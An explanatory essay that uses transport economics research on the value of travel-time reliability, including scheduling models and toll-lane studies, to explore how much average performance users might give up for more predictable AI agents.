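# Average performance against predictability in AI systems: what travellers' choices show and what users want

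## Average performance, spread and forecastability

A choice between uncertain options usually depends on how good the result is on average and how far any single result may fall from that average. Transport economists have studied this choice among road users for decades. A commuter might have two routes to work. The motorway takes her 25 minutes on four days out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth, when a crash blocks a lane, so it averages 30 minutes. The back road takes 33 or 35 minutes, each about half the time, and averages 34. Plenty of people would still take the back road, accepting a trip that is four minutes longer on average because its length varies less.

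AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, present the same choice. Suppose a bookkeeper can hand the weekly accounts to either of two agents. The first saves her 60 minutes a week in four weeks out of five, but in the fifth it makes a mistake that leaves her 40 minutes worse off than doing the work herself. It saves her an average of 40 minutes a week. The second saves her either 34 or 38 minutes every week, an average of 36.

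How much average performance is it worth giving up for results that vary less, or for failures that users can foresee? Travellers' choices show how people value a similar trade-off, but those values apply to AI only to the extent that the reasons behind them do. The answer also depends on who is choosing, since the developers, companies and regulators responsible for an AI system may want a different balance from its users.

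### Averages, spread and attitudes to risk

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For the motorway, that is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 minutes. An AI system's expected performance is the same kind of average, taken over all the ways a task could turn out.

Spread is how much results vary around the average, and the usual measure is the standard deviation. This is the square root of the average squared distance from the average, with each result weighted by its probability. The motorway's results lie 5 and 20 minutes from its average. The squares are 25 and 400, and their weighted average is 100, so the standard deviation is 10 minutes. The back road's is 1 minute. The standard deviations for the two bookkeeping agents are 40 minutes and 2 minutes.

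Travel times can vary widely. *The Valuation of Travel Time Variability* (Fosgerau, 2016) reports that in central Stockholm the standard deviation of rush-hour travel time averages 25% of the mean and reaches 75% on some routes. But a steadier route is not always slower. *Does Travel Time Reliability Matter?*, a primer from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a test on three Sundays in 2009 in which two vehicles left the same starting point together once an hour, one taking Interstate 295 and the other the New Jersey Turnpike. Trips on Interstate 295 averaged 58.6 minutes with a standard deviation of 2.89 minutes, while those on the Turnpike averaged 59.5 minutes with a standard deviation of 5.53 minutes. Interstate 295 was both faster on average and steadier on those days, so travellers did not have to choose between speed and predictability. The choice is hard when the steadier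 option is worse in some other way.

An average and a standard deviation can leave out important differences between gambles. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets that all have an expected value of 4.5. The first is a coin toss that pays 10 or costs 1, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The second is a coin toss that pays 1,000,010 or costs 1,000,001, with a standard deviation of about a million. The third is a lottery with a million balls, one of which pays about 5.5 million while every other costs 1, and its standard deviation is about 5,500. By that measure the lottery is far safer than the second coin toss, even though its buyer is almost certain to lose. Some measures therefore cover only the bad end of the distribution. One of them is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result within a stated worst share of cases.

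People differ in how much uncertainty bothers them. Suppose someone can have either $40 for sure or a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The coin toss has an expected value of $50 and a standard deviation of $50. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average, so she takes the coin toss. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, so she would take a sure $50 over the coin toss. If she also takes the $40, she gives up $10 of average winnings to avoid the uncertainty.

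The standard account of her choice uses utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Under expected utility theory, as Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets it out, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

The shape of the utility function u determines how risk-averse a person is, and so how much spread she will accept. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, she values a 50% chance of $100 less than a certain $50. If utility is the square root of the money, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while $40 is worth about 6.3, so she takes the $40. She would prefer any certain amount above $25 to the gamble. With a gentler curve, where utility is the money raised to the power 0.9, that threshold rises to about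 $46, so she gambles even though she is still risk-averse.

In this theory she is risk-averse about money but risk-neutral about utility. She still maximises an average, but of utility rather than dollars. So a claim that somebody "is risk-averse" means little unless it specifies the quantity, such as dollars, minutes or points on a test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between using expected utility theory to prescribe how people should choose and using it to describe how they do choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from intuitive judgements, laboratory experiments and field data that people rarely behave as expected-utility maximisers and most often lean towards caution.

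### What "predictable" can mean

When users ask for a predictable AI system, they may want any of three properties. *Consistency* means that the system gives the same result when it repeats a task. *Low spread* means that its results stay close to their average across tasks. *Forecastability* is how accurately a user can judge in advance whether the system will do well on a given task. "Predictability" alone is best used as the general term for low spread, high forecastability or both.

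Average performance, spread and forecastability are often correlated, but they can vary independently. Suppose three agents that read invoices each have an average accuracy score of 60 out of 100, and their client rejects anything below 60.

| Agent | What it does | Same result on a rerun? | Narrow range of scores? | Can the user foresee success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scores 100 on six invoices in ten and 0 on the rest; always the same invoices, with no visible sign of which | Yes | No (standard deviation 49) | No |
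| B | Scores 58 or 62, at random, on every run | No | Yes (standard deviation 2) | No: acceptance is a coin toss |
| C | Scores 100 when its servers are quiet (60% of the time) and 0 when they are busy; a status page shows which | No | No (standard deviation 49) | Yes |

Anyone who knows Agent B's average can guess its score to within two points. For most purposes, this narrow spread makes the other two properties unimportant. They matter here only because the client's cut-off falls in the middle of the range.

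Consistency has the most obvious commercial appeal. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's service agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. They argue that an agent which always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task, because its operator can find the weak spots and put guardrails around them. They are right, but the benefit depends on the operator finding the pattern. Agent A is perfectly consistent, but that doesn't help a user with a new invoice. Rabanser and colleagues also note that a brainstorming tool which offered the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

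*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses six imaginary self-driving systems to isolate forecastability. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but their failures are distributed differently. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Forecasting two others well requires both facts, and the last two show no simple pattern in either. A passenger in the first car can look at the map and decide whether to drive herself, but in the last two neither the map nor the weather tells her anything useful.

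Forecastability also depends on the forecaster. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average forecasting error that can be achieved by any predictor from a stated family with a stated budget of data and computing power. The same system can therefore be more or less predictable under a different family or budget. Some error may remain whatever the budget. If each attempt succeeds at random with probability 0.7, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its average squared error is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²).

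Fosgerau points out that someone who knew only the observed travel times would regard all their variation as random, while a fully informed traveller would find none of it random. Experienced commuters are somewhere in between. This is why the Federal Highway Administration separates congestion from unreliability. A road that is slow every weekday at eight can still be reliable, since drivers expect the delay and plan for it.

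None of the three properties is worth much alone. A system that fails at everything has no spread and can be forecast perfectly. If a system never fails, it has all three properties, and there is no need to choose between average performance and predictability. The choice matters for systems between these extremes, and the published positions on it are fairly bold. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance, and Rabanser and colleagues hold that a system which fails in expected ways is preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. To serve as general rules, these positions need numbers for how rare the failures are and how much harm an unexpected one does.

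### A taste for certainty and the cost of surprises

People can make the same choice for quite different reasons. A person might take the $40 because she dislikes gambling, or because her train ticket home costs $40 and, if she gambled, she would have an even chance of winning nothing and spending the night at the station.

A preference for certainty is easiest to see when nothing else could explain the choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one. They have a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of one at the other. If the dull dinner is worth 1, the good one 2.2 and missing out 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.1, so both would take it if they maximised expected utility. Nate does, but Kate books the dull restaurant. She agrees with Nate about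 the food and the odds but gives more weight to the possible loss. An AI assistant given only the diners' ratings and the probabilities would get one diner's choice wrong. One could argue that Kate values certainty itself, so her utilities differ from Nate's. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge this argument but prefer to keep attitudes to risk separate from utilities.

Economists have traditionally cared less about the difference. Stefánsson explains that many of them treated utility as a device for predicting choices, so the difference didn't matter if a dislike of risk and a declining value of money predicted the same choices. This approach works less well for small stakes. Stefánsson recounts a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person who maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any level of wealth. She must also refuse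 an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning a larger sum, however large that sum is. Hardly anyone would do that, so the declining value of money probably doesn't explain why people turn down small gambles, and most errands that people hand to AI agents are small gambles.

The practical consequences of lateness can lead the commuter to choose the more predictable road even if she has no distaste for risk. In this example, her shift starts at 9:00, she leaves at 8:25, and each minute of lateness does her as much harm as three minutes of driving. The motorway takes 30 minutes on average but makes her 15 minutes late one day in five. Lateness therefore adds the equivalent of 0.2 × 15 × 3 = 9 minutes of driving, for an average total of 39. The back road takes 34 minutes and never makes her late. Leaving at 8:10 would keep her on time on the motorway, but she would arrive 25 minutes early on four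 days out of five, so she chooses the back road. She is risk-neutral about the combined harm of driving and lateness, but would look risk-averse to an observer who counted only travel minutes.

Which reason applies matters for the design of AI systems. Practical problems come from the situation, and an easy way to check or undo an agent's work would remove many of them, but Kate would still be cautious.

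Travel research mainly concerns the practical costs. Its two central quantities are the value of time, which is what a traveller would pay to cut her average travel time by one hour, and the value of reliability, which is what she would pay to cut the standard deviation by one hour. The reliability ratio is the second divided by the first. Researchers usually explain the value of reliability by travellers' schedules. In *Simulating Travel Reliability*, Noland, Small and colleagues (1997) separate the cost of arriving at an inconvenient time from a "planning cost", the nuisance of not being able to arrange one's day. Using a survey of more than 700 Los Angeles commuters, they found that uncertainty itself added almost no cost beyond that of arriving early or late. However, they assumed that travellers minimise expected cost, and they concede that their estimates of the cost of lateness may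 already include any risk aversion, so their result cannot rule out a preference for certainty.

Other researchers doubt that schedules explain everything. In *Integrating the Mean-Variance and Scheduling Approaches*, Li, Tu and Hensher (2015) compare two trips that leave at 8:30 for a 9:00 start. One arrives between 9:00 and 9:20, the other between 9:05 and 9:15. Both are ten minutes late on average, so if every late minute is equally bad, a traveller who cared only about her schedule would be indifferent. Li and colleagues suspect that many would prefer the narrower range. *Valuations of travel time variability in scheduling versus mean-variance models* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Franklin, 2012) found a similar gap between what schedules explain and what travellers prefer in Swedish survey data. It suggests that part of the gap may come from anxiety, the effort of deciding, and the effort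 of keeping a contingency plan. Of these, only anxiety comes close to a taste for certainty. The other two are also practical burdens of not knowing when one will arrive.

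## Why travellers pay for reliable travel times

A commuter has to decide when to leave home before she knows how long the trip will take. If she leaves late, a crash on the motorway can make her miss the start of her shift, but if she leaves early, she has to wait in the car park on most days. Transport economists derive the value of reliability from this decision.

### Choosing when to leave

The most common version is the step model. Each minute of travel costs the commuter α, each minute she arrives before her preferred time costs a further β, and each minute she arrives after it costs a further γ:

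cost = α × (minutes of travel) + β × (minutes early) + γ × (minutes late)

A traveller who arrives at work early loses time she could have spent at home. The model is called the step model because the value of a minute at work jumps at the moment she is due.

Carrion and Levinson (2012), in *Value of travel time reliability*, trace the idea to Gaver, who in 1968 studied how much of a head start travellers should allow for uncertain delays. Vickrey used the same costs in a 1969 model of commuters queueing at a bottleneck, and Small estimated them for trips to work in 1982. Noland and Small (1995), in *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute*, combine Small's estimates with a value of time of $6.40 an hour. Being an hour early then costs $3.90, and being an hour late costs $15.21. Later authors often round the ratios of these three values to α = 2,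 β = 1 and γ = 4, as the examples here do.

To find the best departure time, suppose the commuter considers leaving one minute earlier. On days when she would have been early anyway, she waits one more minute, which costs β. On days when she would have been late, she is late by one minute less, which saves γ. If p is her chance of being late, leaving earlier pays as long as γp is greater than β(1 − p). At the best departure time the two are equal, so

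p = β / (β + γ)

With β = 1 and γ = 4, she should be late one day in five, because avoiding the last few late arrivals would mean many more minutes of waiting on all the other days. For a trip to the airport, where a late minute might be 99 times as bad as an early one, the same formula gives a 1% chance of being late.

This formula has no term for how reliable the road is. Two commuters with the same β and γ will both be late one day in five, even if one takes a chaotic motorway and the other a steady back road. The one on the motorway allows for the variation by leaving earlier. Counting late arrivals is therefore a poor way to find out which roads are unreliable.

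To work out how early that is, write the travel time as T = μ + σX. Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and X is the delay measured in standard deviations, so it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. X carries the shape of the distribution, such as whether long delays are much more common than equally large time savings. The commuter should allow enough time for a share γ/(β + γ) of trips, or 80% in this case:

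time to allow = μ + σz

where z is the value of X that 80% of trips stay below. The extra time σz is her safety margin. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, z is 0.84. She then allows the average travel time plus 0.84 standard deviations.

### What spread costs

The safety margin grows in proportion to the standard deviation, and so do the minutes she spends waiting and the minutes by which she is late. Adding up their costs at the best departure time gives

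lowest average cost = αμ + (β + γ)Hσ

The factor H is the average of X over the worst share p of trips, multiplied by p. Fosgerau and Karlström (2010), in *The value of reliability*, call it the mean lateness factor and write it as an integral:

H = ∫ F⁻¹(s) ds, from s = γ/(β + γ) to s = 1

where F⁻¹(s) is the value of X that a share s of trips stay below. The value of time is therefore α and the value of reliability is (β + γ)H, so

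reliability ratio = (β + γ)H / α

Because (β + γ)p equals β, the value of reliability simplifies to β times the average of X over the worst share p of trips, a measure closely related to CVaR. If travel times are normally distributed, the worst fifth of trips take on average 1.40 standard deviations longer than the mean. The value of reliability is therefore 1 × 1.40, and the reliability ratio is 1.40 / 2 = 0.70. The commuter would accept 0.7 minutes of extra average travel time to cut the standard deviation by one minute.

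Now give her two routes to a job that starts at 9:00, both with normally distributed travel times.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 30 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Standard deviation | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Safety margin | 8.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time to allow | 38.4 minutes | 35.7 minutes |
| Cost of travelling | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Average cost of arriving early | 9.5 | 1.9 |
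| Average cost of arriving late | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 74.0 | 70.8 |

Route B is slower on average, but it suits her better overall and lets her leave home almost three minutes later. She would prefer it as long as its average stayed below 35.6 minutes. About two-thirds of what she loses from Route A's variability comes from arriving early, because her safety margin already prevents most of the lateness.

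Noland and Small derived exact costs for two distributions of delay: the uniform, where all delays up to some maximum are equally likely, and the exponential, where short delays are more likely than long ones. In *The valuation of reliability for personal travel*, Bates, Polak and colleagues (2001) argued that for many other distributions the cost would be roughly proportional to the standard deviation. Fosgerau and Karlström then proved that it is exactly proportional for any distribution, provided the distribution's shape stays the same while its average and standard deviation change.

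The shape of the travel time distribution matters most to people with strict deadlines. Fosgerau and Karlström measured travel times on 11 kilometres of a congested road into Copenhagen, where long delays were more common than in a normal distribution. For someone who accepts a 20% chance of being late, H was 0.293, against 0.28 for the normal distribution, which raises the reliability ratio only from 0.70 to 0.73. For someone who accepts only a 5% chance, H was 0.142 against 0.103, which is nearly 40% higher. A value of reliability estimated on one road can therefore be wrong for another, even if the travellers have the same preferences.

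The commuter's departure time depends only on the travel time that 80% of trips stay below. If the worst crashes began to block the road for two hours instead of one, that travel time might not change, and she would leave when she always had, but her average cost would rise. Zang, Batley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Travel Time Unreliability*, propose valuing delays beyond the safety margin separately. In some of their numerical examples, these delays make up more than 10% of the total trip cost. The step model already includes their cost in H, but a planner who looks only at the standard deviation could miss a change in them.

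The formula also depends on the assumption that the distribution of travel times is the same whenever she leaves, which is false in rush hour. Fosgerau and Karlström found that, on the Copenhagen road, this assumption overstates the value of reliability by only about 1%. Another assumption is that she can leave at any moment. When trains or buses run to a timetable, the cost is no longer exactly proportional to the standard deviation.

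A fixed penalty for being late at all causes a similar problem, because commuters are then no longer all late equally often. Small estimates this penalty at 58 cents, however short the delay, and Noland and Small keep it in their model. With exponentially distributed delays, their commuter accepts a 15% chance of being late when the standard deviation is 5 minutes, and 19% when it is 30 minutes. Without the penalty, she would accept about 20% in both cases. On the steadier road, a few extra minutes are enough to avoid most of the penalties, so she allows more extra time relative to the standard deviation.

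In Noland and Small's example, random delays average 10 minutes and have an exponential distribution. The delay itself costs $1.07 a trip, and arriving early or late costs another $1.14, including the fixed penalty. For uniformly distributed delays with the same standard deviation, their table puts the cost of arriving early or late at only 4 cents, and they conclude that this cost is minor in the uniform case. The 4-cent figure seems to be an arithmetic error, since their own formula gives about 91 cents.

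These figures leave out the time the trip would take without random delay. When Fosgerau and Karlström count the whole trip on the Copenhagen road, spread accounts for around 15% of the cost of travel time. Surveys and toll-road data provide more direct estimates of what travellers pay.

### Commitment and deadlines

Like the commuter in the earlier motorway example, this one is risk-neutral about her total cost. Spread in travel times raises her average cost because, once she has left, an extra minute on the road adds more to her cost if she is late than if she is early. While she is still early, the minute adds only 1, because she loses 2 by travelling but saves 1 by waiting less. Once she is late, it adds 6. A ten-minute delay can therefore hurt her much more than a ten-minute saving helps. Fosgerau and Karlström describe this kink in the cost at the deadline as a minimal way of introducing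 risk aversion, in this case about travel time.

Variable travel times add 14 to her average cost on Route A only because she has to choose a departure time before she knows how long the trip will take. Suppose an infallible app told her the travel time each morning before she left. She would leave exactly that long before 9:00 and always arrive on time. Her average cost would be 60 on Route A and 68 on Route B, so she would switch to Route A, the faster route, even though its travel times would vary as much as before. *Scheduling preferences and the value of travel time information* (Engelson and Fosgerau, 2020) shows that a forecast does not have to be perfect to be useful.

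Variation in travel time is a serious problem for a traveller when arriving early and arriving late are both bad for her, and she cannot correct for either after leaving. If she didn't mind waiting at work, she could leave so early that she was almost never late, and the variation would hardly matter to her. She would also have no reason to allow a safety margin if being late had no consequences.

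So an employer can reduce the cost of an unreliable road by offering flexible hours. Noland and Small consider a commuter on flexible hours who finds a late minute no worse than an early one and faces no fixed penalty. She is late half the time by her own standard. With their dollar figures and a normal distribution, her reliability ratio is 0.49, compared with 0.85 for a commuter with fixed hours (again leaving out the fixed penalty). The same variation in travel times therefore costs her a little over half as much.

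Fosgerau and Karlström point out that many decisions outside commuting have this structure. Airlines set the slack in a timetable before they know the delays, and manufacturers decide how durable to make a product before they know how heavily people will use it. Someone who hands a report to an AI agent the night before it is due also commits before knowing the result.

The model leaves out the time other people lose waiting for someone who is late to a meeting, which the traveller may not fully take into account. Fosgerau describes an analysis of two people travelling to the same meeting, in which the loss depends on whether their delays coincide. If the same snowstorm holds up both of them, neither spends much time waiting for the other, but if only one is stuck, the other loses time too. A traveller can therefore value her own reliability too little from the point of view of the people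 who depend on her.

### Travellers without a sharp deadline

Plenty of people have no moment at which lateness begins. A researcher with flexible hours may simply find that time at home becomes less valuable as the morning goes on, while time at the office becomes more valuable as colleagues arrive. Fosgerau and Engelson (2010), in *The value of travel time variance*, analyse travellers like this with what Fosgerau calls the slope model. The value of a minute in each place changes steadily with the clock, instead of jumping at a deadline:

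value of a minute at home = α − β(t − t\*)

value of a minute at work = α + γ(t − t\*)

Here t\* is the time at which she would move from home to work if the trip took no time. β and γ now stand for how quickly the two values change, so their sizes can't be compared with those in the step model.

The best departure time is γμ/(β + γ) minutes before t\*. It depends on the average travel time but not on the standard deviation, so this traveller adds no safety margin. If she leaves a minute earlier, she loses a minute at home and gains one at work. The value of that extra minute at work rises in a straight line with her arrival time, so its average over all possible arrival times equals its value at the average arrival time. More spread around the same average therefore doesn't change her best departure time.

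She still loses from spread. If she arrives ten minutes later than average, she misses ten minutes at work that are worth more than the ten she gains by arriving ten minutes earlier than average. The loss grows with the square of the deviation, and its average is

cost of spread = (γ/2)σ²

The variance, σ², is the square of the standard deviation. The shape of the distribution makes no difference in this model, so a value estimated on one road is easier to apply to another than in the step model. Fosgerau and Engelson show that the result also holds for buses and trains that run at fixed intervals.

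The two models can give very different costs for very unreliable trips. Suppose the cost of spread is 14 in both models when the standard deviation is 10 minutes. If the standard deviation doubles to 20, the cost rises to 28 in the step model and 56 in the slope model. If it falls to 2, the costs are 2.8 and 0.56. The slope model has no single reliability ratio, because the value of a one-minute reduction in the standard deviation depends on how large the standard deviation already is. The model's lines also cannot stay straight forever, and Fosgerau and Engelson treat them as an approximation around the time of the trip.

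In the slope model, whether a traveller dislikes spread in travel times depends on her schedule, and some travellers gain from it. If time at the destination becomes less valuable as it passes, as it might at a party that is winding down, ten minutes gained by arriving early are worth more than ten minutes lost by arriving late. A traveller who maximises her average benefit would then prefer the less predictable of two trips with the same average travel time, as long as time at her starting point loses value even faster.

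*Estimating exponential scheduling preferences* (Hjorth, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) used a survey in Stockholm to compare how well several kinds of scheduling preference describe real commuters. According to Fosgerau's account of the work, the step model best described commuters with fixed working hours, and the slope model was better for those with flexible hours. In the version that fitted best, the value of a minute at home stayed constant and only the value of a minute at work changed. The division between fixed and flexible hours makes sense, although Hjorth and colleagues call their results "not decisive".

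In the step model, someone who lives farther from work leaves earlier by the full extra travel time and arrives when everyone else does. In the slope model, she leaves somewhat earlier and arrives somewhat later. Using data on 175 actual car trips to work in central Copenhagen, Fosgerau and Engelson found that commuters left 0.73 minutes earlier and arrived 0.31 minutes later for each extra kilometre. That pattern fits the slope model, but the sample was small and they did not control for other differences between commuters. They acknowledge that well-paid professionals who can arrive when they like may also live in distant suburbs. Earlier studies disagree about whether people with long commutes arrive later.

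### Adding up delays along a trip

The choice between standard deviation and variance also matters to planners, who usually calculate the cost of a trip by adding up the costs of its parts. Average travel times add up easily: a 10-minute leg and a 20-minute leg make an average of 30 minutes. Standard deviations generally do not. If two legs each have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and their delays are independent, the whole trip has a standard deviation of

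√(5² + 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.1 minutes

and not 10. A bad delay on one leg often coincides with a quick run on the other, so the two partly cancel out. The variances do add up: 25 + 25 = 50.

In the step model, the value of improving one stretch of road therefore depends on how variable the others are. Removing all the variation from the first leg cuts the standard deviation of the trip by 2.1 minutes, from 7.1 to 5. Removing it from the second leg afterwards cuts the remaining 5 minutes. The two improvements are identical, but the second appears to be worth more than twice as much as the first, and doing them in the other order would reverse their values. When the cost depends on variance, each improvement reduces the variance by 25 and has the same value in either order.

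A planner might prefer the slope model simply because its cost of spread adds up across independent parts of a trip. Hjorth and colleagues show that, if the value of time changes smoothly, few other models have this property. The value of a minute at the origin must be constant, and the value of a minute at the destination must follow a straight line or an exponential curve. But Fosgerau and Engelson warn against choosing a model for its convenience, and a smoothly changing value of time may not capture the deadline of a nurse whose shift starts at 9:00.

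Variances also add up only when the delays are uncorrelated. If the same snowfall always slows both legs by the same amount, their standard deviations of 5 minutes each add up to 10 minutes for the trip. The trip's variance is then 100, so a planner who added the two legs' variances of 25 would count only half the cost of the variability.

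## How much travellers pay for reliability

Some American motorways have tolled express lanes beside the free ones. Drivers who pay the toll get a faster, more predictable trip. On many of these roads, the toll rises when traffic is heavy, which keeps the express lanes moving. Drivers pay with real money, so the lanes provide the most direct evidence of what reliability is worth to them, but it is hard to tell how much of each toll pays for reliability and how much for speed.

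### Toll lanes in California, Washington and Texas

Small, Winston and Yan (2002), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, studied a ten-mile stretch of State Route 91, which commuters use to get from the inland suburbs of Los Angeles to jobs nearer the coast. In each direction, drivers could choose between four free lanes and two express lanes, where morning tolls ran from $1.65 to $3.30 depending on the hour. A telephone survey recorded the choices of 438 commuters. Another 110 answered a postal survey, in which half both reported what they had done on each day of a working week and chose between hypothetical trips, while the rest did one or the other. Travel times came from field measurements on eleven days. When morning traffic was worst, around 7:15, the express lanes saved a median of 5.6 minutes.

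Small and colleagues measured spread as the difference between the 80th and 50th percentiles of travel time. If half of all trips take less than 20 minutes and 80% take less than 26, this gap is 6 minutes. They preferred it to the standard deviation, which was high early in the rush hour partly because some days had hardly any traffic. Commuters probably don't mind those days, and the percentile gap counts only the slow ones.

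*Using Empirical Data to Find the Best Measure of Travel Time Reliability* (Alemazkoor, Burris and Danda, 2015) reports that the version of the study published in 2005 valued reliability at $19.56 an hour, or about 85% of the average wage. *The Value of Urgency* (Bento, Roth and Waxman, 2020) gives the study's value of time as slightly higher, at 93% of the wage. Cutting the percentile gap by an hour was therefore worth about 0.9 times as much as cutting the trip by an hour. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the gap is 0.84 standard deviations, so the reliability ratio is a little under 0.8.

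Brent and Gross (2018), in *Dynamic road pricing and the value of time and reliability*, examined a lane whose toll changes with the traffic. *Behavioral Responses to Congestion Pricing* (Gross, 2018), a dissertation that covers the same research, identifies the road as State Route 167 in Washington State. Each car that enters the lane raises the toll, so earlier researchers had found that drivers used express lanes more when the toll was higher. After correcting for this, Brent and Gross found that a 10% higher toll cut use by 1.6%. They concluded that drivers mainly valued reliability over time savings, to a degree that varied with the time of day and the direction of the commute.

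The blogger Brandon Donnelly gives their figures as about $3 an hour for time and $23 for reliability. The ratio would be more than seven, far above most others, because the value of time is very low. The value of reliability is close to the one on State Route 91.

In Texas, the value drivers placed on reliability was hard to detect. Alemazkoor and colleagues used sensor records of 4.5 million trips on the Katy Freeway in Houston in April 2012, and estimated how long each trip would have taken in the lanes the driver didn't choose. With only travel time and the toll in the model, drivers valued time at $2.78 an hour off-peak, $9.09 in the periods on either side of the peak, and $10.52 at the peak. When the researchers added reliability, using the standard deviation, the 95th percentile and other measures, many of the models gave implausible results.

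One possible reason is that slow periods were also unreliable ones. The correlation between travel time and several of the measures, including the standard deviation, was above 0.6, so their effects are hard to separate. Alemazkoor and colleagues suggest that reliability may also matter little to Houston drivers because they can see current travel times on roadside signs and a website. Like the commuter with the infallible app, they already know roughly how long each route will take.

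### Paying a fixed sum to be on time

Bento and colleagues found that most of the money drivers spend on express lanes may pay for neither time savings nor reliability as economists usually measure them. They studied a 10.5-mile stretch of Interstate 10 into downtown Los Angeles, where a toll lane opened in February 2013. The toll changes every five minutes, but each driver sees it before entering and pays that price for the whole trip. The records cover 433,623 trips by 26,833 drivers on weekday mornings over ten months.

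For each trip, Bento and colleagues calculated the time saved from the speed of the free lanes alongside. They measured reliability by the same percentile gap as Small and colleagues, taken over the previous 30 days. They then fitted this equation:

toll = fixed sum + (value of time × time saved) + (value of reliability × reduction in percentile gap)

For the 9,054 drivers with at least five trips, they fitted it to each driver separately and averaged the results.

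| What the driver buys | Price | Average amount per trip | Part of the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | $8.19 an hour | 4.2 minutes | $0.57 |
| Reliability | $17.61 an hour | 0.6 minutes | $0.18 |
| Urgency | $3.24 a trip | – | $3.24 |

The fixed sum, called the value of urgency, is the amount a driver pays for getting into the lane, however much time she saves there. It plays the same role as the step model's fixed penalty for being late at all. If she has to clock in by 8:00, saving the two minutes that get her there on time is worth a lot to her, but saving another two is worth very little.

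Bento and colleagues attribute 87% of what drivers pay to urgency, a figure they kept in the 2024 journal version of their paper. It looks slightly too high. Dividing the $3.24 attributed to urgency by $3.73, the average toll for all drivers, gives 87%. But the $3.24 comes from drivers with at least five trips, who paid an average toll of $3.98, so the share is 81%. Either way, urgency accounts for most of the toll.

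The raw data make the finding believable. The tenth of trips that saved the least time saved an average of 23 seconds and cost $3.20, while the tenth that saved the most saved 11 minutes and cost $4.95. Someone who paid $3.20 just to save 23 seconds would be valuing her time at nearly $500 an hour, but the most common cars in the lane were Honda Civics, Toyota Corollas and Toyota Camrys. Use of the lane rose shortly before 8:00 and 8:30, when many people start work, and the estimated value of urgency dropped after 8:00.

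The fixed sum was higher, at $3.62, after the operator put up signs in October 2013 showing the expected time saving, which suggests that drivers were not paying it just because they overestimated the saving. Overestimation could explain the whole sum only if every driver overestimated the saving by 24 minutes. Drivers might also be paying for a smoother or safer ride, so Bento and colleagues compared weekday mornings with weekends for 758 people who used the lane at both times. The fixed sum was $0.90 at weekends and $2.44 higher on weekday mornings. Comfort and safety could therefore account for up to 90 cents of the weekday sum, though some weekend drivers are presumably in a hurry too.

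A more serious weakness is that drivers don't choose the toll. An algorithm sets it from the number of cars in the lane, and someone who paid $4 might have been willing to pay $10. The split between time, reliability and urgency assumes that drivers' willingness to pay rises with time saved in the same way as tolls do. The records also cover only people who entered the lane. Many of them were probably running late, and commuters who had left home early enough stayed in the free lanes. If a commuter needs the lane one morning in ten, a value of $3.24 on those mornings averages 32 cents per commute.

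These results complicate claims that drivers on express lanes are mostly buying reliability. On Interstate 10, reliability is worth about twice as much per hour as time, but it accounts for less than 5% of the toll because the express lane narrows the percentile gap by only 36 seconds. A high reliability ratio doesn't measure how much reliability people get for their money. If a model has no term for a fixed sum, its estimates of the value of reliability or speed may also include some of the value of arriving on time.

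Part of the value of urgency is a cost of unreliability, which drivers pay on the days when the road is slow. It would therefore be equally wrong to conclude that unreliable roads cost them little. Many people are late because the road was slower than they expected. If travel times never varied, a commuter could leave at the right moment every day and would need the express lane only when she overslept.

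### Reviews and official values

Carrion and Levinson collected 68 reliability ratios from 17 studies and put them on a common scale, using the standard deviation. The ratios range from 0.08 to 3.29. The median of the study averages is 0.91, and 11 of the 17 lie between 0.65 and 1.5. The table shows some of them.

| Place | Travellers | Type of choice | Average ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
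| California (State Route 91) | Car commuters | Real and hypothetical | 1.47 | 0.91–1.95 |
| California (Interstate 15) | Motorway drivers | Real | 1.17 | 0.91–1.47 |
| Minnesota | Car commuters with GPS devices | Real | 0.91 | 0.47–1.20 |
| Texas (Austin) | Commuters choosing how to travel | Real and hypothetical | 0.26 | one estimate |
| Netherlands | Several groups | Hypothetical | 1.35 | 0.74–2.40 |
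| Spain | Commuters | Hypothetical | 0.98 | one estimate |
| Australia | Commuters and others | Hypothetical | 0.70 | 0.08–1.59 |
| UK (1993) | General travellers | Hypothetical | 0.55 | one estimate |
| UK (2006) | Bus passengers | Hypothetical | 0.10 | one estimate |

Of the 68 estimates, 19 come from a single study of State Route 91 and more than half come from California, so the evidence is less broad than their number might suggest. To find out why the ratios differ, Carrion and Levinson regressed them on region, time of day, year, type of data and type of choice. They call the results inconclusive, since the regression explained only about a quarter of the variation. The one clear effect was that ratios were higher in California than in Australia, perhaps because of congestion.

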